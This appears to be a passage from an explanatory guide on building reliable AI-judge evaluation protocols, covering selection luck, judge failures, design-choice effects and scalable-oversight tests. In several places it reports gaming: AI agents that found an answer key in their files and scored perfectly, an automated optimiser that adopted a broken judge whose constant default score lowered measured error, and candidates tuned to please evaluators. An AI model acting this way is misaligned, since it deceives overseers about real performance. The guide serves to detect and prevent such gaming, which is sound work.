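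The foundation can fix this by testing the winner on fresh questions and reporting only that score. Luck on the first questions doesn't carry over, so the new score is right on average. If the foundation also wants to know how far ahead the winner is, it should give the runner-up the same fresh questions. But if the winner came first because the evaluator favours its style, the winner will benefit from that again on the new questions, so experts should label some of the fresh answers.

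A developer can exploit luck deliberately. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private models there before releasing Llama 4, and that some developers could choose which scores to publish. The paper recommends that the site publish every score, including those of private versions.

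Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much a developer could gain by reporting the best of 27 versions if AI judges replaced the voters. The figures are in Elo points, a rating scale borrowed from chess:

| Protocol | Gain with 4,676 comparisons in total | Projected gain with 3,464 comparisons per model |
|---|---|---|
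| One judge and one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Average of three judges and five prompts | 32 | 7 |

More comparisons reduce the noise from the choice of questions, but not the noise from using one particular judge and prompt. Averaging over several judges and prompts reduces that noise and the gain from exploiting it. Testing the winner on fresh questions removes the luck that remains in its score after averaging.

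### How complexity fails

Suppose a protocol has five steps: the candidate answers, software extracts the answer, the evaluator asks a follow-up question, the evaluator judges the reply, and software reads the verdict. If each step works 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, all five steps work for only 77 percent of answers (0.95⁵). About 68 of the foundation's 300 subjective answers will then have a fault in at least one step.

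A judge can break without its measured error getting worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of computer code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the software couldn't read, so the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because the original judge had been too generous, the constant 3 reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92. The system adopted the broken instructions as an improvement, and only a human check caught the mistake.

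Missing verdicts can also change a ranking if they affect some candidates more than others. In Beesetty (2026), *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, a study of how 12 models fail at maths, errors in the procedure removed 60 of 2,376 records. One model lost 28 of its 198, while five lost none. Suppose software can't read 10 percent of the verdicts on candidate A and counts those answers as bad. If 70 percent of A's answers are good, A will score about 63 percent and rank below a candidate with 65 percent good answers and no missing verdicts.

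Complex protocols also have more settings to adjust. Six settings with three options each allow 729 versions of a protocol, and a designer who tries enough of them will probably find one that gives a result they like. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this danger in *Large Language Model Hacking*, which covers social science research that uses language models to label texts and then tests hypotheses on the labels. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect, a researcher could have produced a statistically significant one by choosing among 18 models and a few prompts. Even without intent to mislead, the more capable models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 percent of hypotheses. Baumann and colleagues found that readers can hardly detect such tuning afterwards, so they recommend registering the settings in advance and reporting every combination tried.

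An honest designer can also fit a judge too closely to the examples used to tune it. Wahi's team adjusted a judge until it matched the reference ratings on 80 percent of a set of 15 code collections, but it matched them on only 52 percent of the full set of 54.

A protocol's result can depend on a setting that nobody thinks of as a choice. Beesetty's judge looked for evidence of several kinds of mistake in each wrong answer. Software then tested for those kinds in a fixed order and gave each answer a single label. Half of the wrong answers showed more than one kind. Swapping two of the tests changed which mistake was most common for 11 of the 12 models. Across all six possible orders, the share of failures labelled with one particular kind of mistake ranged from 26 to 76 percent. An outsider who didn't know the order could not have predicted the final percentage or worked out what it meant.

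Beesetty then replaced the judge model's elaborate instructions with the short definition, example and yes/no question that human raters had used. The model's chance-corrected agreement with one set of raters rose from 0.15 to 0.64, about the same as the agreement between people, so the original instructions had caused most of the disagreement.

### Which design choices matter

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten judge models under many designs. The judges rated how positive or toxic sentences were, and decided whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct. The table gives the average effect of changing one design choice while keeping the others fixed. The last column is about leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer.

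| Design choice | Positivity rating (points on a 1–7 scale) | Toxicity rating (points on a 1–7 scale) | Accuracy of right/wrong verdicts (percentage points) | Leniency (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | not tested | not tested |
| Detail of the prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 18.1 |
| Reasoning effort | not tested | not tested | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Judge model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 23.2 |

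Most choices made little difference to accuracy. The choice of model mattered most in three of the four columns, but for toxicity the scale mattered more. Most of the scale's effect came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges gave sentences toxicity ratings that were too high, perhaps because they read zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Without that scale, the average effect of scale was 0.07 points. No model was best under every design. For toxicity, six of the ten models came first under at least one combination of prompt and scale.

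The foundation can conclude that choosing an evaluator is a better use of time than polishing its prompt. Messing's results also support this. On a set of safety ratings, the choice of evaluator accounted for 44 percent of the uncertainty in the average score, while the wording of the prompt alone accounted for less than 0.5 percent.

But the right/wrong verdicts' average accuracy of 96.5 percent would not carry over to the foundation's subjective questions. The judges had the correct answers in front of them, and the researchers counted a verdict as correct whenever at least 90 percent of the designs agreed on it. On the 47 answers where fewer than 90 percent agreed, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5 percent of the time. Leniency also matters, because two equally accurate judges can give a candidate different scores if one's errors are mostly accepting bad answers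 and the other's are mostly rejecting good ones.

### Comparing a protocol with something simpler

A complicated protocol may seem to work because of a much simpler process within it. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and proposed instead that people had answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

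A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can be more accurate than either would be alone, without any skill at questioning the model. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40 percent of a set of four-option questions and, working alone, guesses the others, for an accuracy of 55 percent. The model is right 60 percent of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 76 percent.

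On general knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly, and people who sent none did best. This doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The pattern also didn't appear on questions about long stories that people had no time to read, where few could have known the answer on their own.

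Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, and neither protocol beat the model's own answers:

| Experiment | Model alone (% correct) | People using the model (% correct) | People with the extra step (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning GPT-3.5, with or without its arguments for both answers | 75 | 69 | 73 |
| Checking GPT-4's answers online, with or without its research tips | 75 | 74 | 73 |

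In the second experiment, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after about 20 minutes of research, even when it was wrong. The participants were checking models that usually knew more than they did, so the results don't show that a stronger evaluator would fail. Still, if the foundation adds questioning or deliberation, it should compare the resulting verdicts with those the evaluator reaches from its own answer alone.

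Accuracy can also be the wrong measure of a protocol. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge that believes whatever a model tells it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer on more than 90 percent of a sample of maths problems, so this judge would be right more than 90 percent of the time without checking anything. They propose to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

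ln(judge's probability for the right answer when the model argues for it) − ln(judge's probability for the wrong answer when the model argues for that).

If the probabilities are 80 and 60 percent, the difference is 0.29. The judge that accepts everything assigns 100 percent both times, so its difference is zero.

In a small test with 100 maths questions and a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, debate rewarded truth the most. Letting the judge question a single model rewarded truth less than letting the judge decide alone. The foundation can run the same test on its anchor questions by telling the candidate to argue for the right answer in one session and a wrong answer in another. If a protocol gives both arguments similar scores, it is mostly rewarding persuasiveness.

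### When an extra step is worth keeping

An extra step is justified when a simple verdict would miss something important. If the evaluator favours whichever answer comes first, judging each pair in both orders will reveal the bias. If it accepts plausible mistakes, having it answer the question itself before judging can help. If the candidate has documents that the evaluator lacks, an exchange of reasons can reveal them. In each case, the foundation can name the error that the step should prevent.

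The foundation should remove each step in turn and check whether accuracy on the anchor questions falls. Suppose one step changes 9 percent of the verdicts on 300 anchors, correcting 6 percent and making 3 percent wrong. Accuracy rises by 3 points, but the standard error is 1.7 points, so the gain could be luck. The foundation should drop such a step unless it is cheap to run or does better on fresh anchors. If two steps catch the same errors, each will look useless when removed alone, so the foundation should remove one and then retest the other.

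Only one of Wahi's five attempts to improve the code judge raised the share of ratings that matched the reference above the original 46 percent. Stricter definitions, special rules for known defects and instructions to verify each step all failed to do so. The successful change made the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised the share from 43 to 52 percent, a gain of only five code collections out of 54. Another model had supplied most of the reference ratings.

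The anchors should include some answers that a developer has selected or trained to please the evaluator. Otherwise, a step that protects against gaming may appear to have no effect. The foundation can also plant a question whose recorded answer is absurd, so that no honest candidate could match it. Wahi's team discovered the usefulness of this by accident, when some of its AI agents found the answer key in their files and scored 100 percent on 47 contract cases, including one with a nonsensical answer. Without access to the files, they scored 68 percent.

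| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner does worse on new questions | It was lucky on the first set | Give it and the runner-up fresh questions | Report only the fresh scores |
| The evaluator's scores rise but accuracy on secret anchors doesn't | Someone has tuned the candidate to the evaluator | Have experts label a sample of old and new answers | Stop tuning on the verdicts, and have the evaluator answer first where there is a right answer |
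| Conventional answers beat better-informed ones | The evaluator relies on the standard view | Use anchors on which the standard view was wrong | Give the evaluator the candidate's sources, and correct its scores with expert labels |
| Many answers get the same middling score | Software is filling in verdicts it can't read | Count missing and default verdicts for each candidate | Ask for those verdicts again, and never fill in a score silently |
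| A candidate gets a perfect score | It has found the answers | Plant a question with an absurd recorded answer | Remove its access to the answers and run the test again |
| The result depends on the order of the scoring rules | Some answers fit several categories | Try every order | Report each category separately |
| A different evaluator reverses the ranking | The evaluators make different kinds of error | Count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected anchors for each candidate | Correct each candidate's score, or average two or three strong evaluators |
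| The protocol works well only on the examples used to design it | The designer tried too many settings on too few examples | Test it on labelled answers that the designer has not seen | Fix the settings in advance and report every version tried |
| Questioning or deliberation seems to help | One model is simply deferring to the other | Compare the verdicts with those from the evaluator's own answer alone | Drop the step if it adds nothing |
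| Nobody can explain a candidate's score | The protocol has too many steps | Remove one step at a time and measure accuracy on the anchors | Keep only the steps whose removal lowers accuracy |
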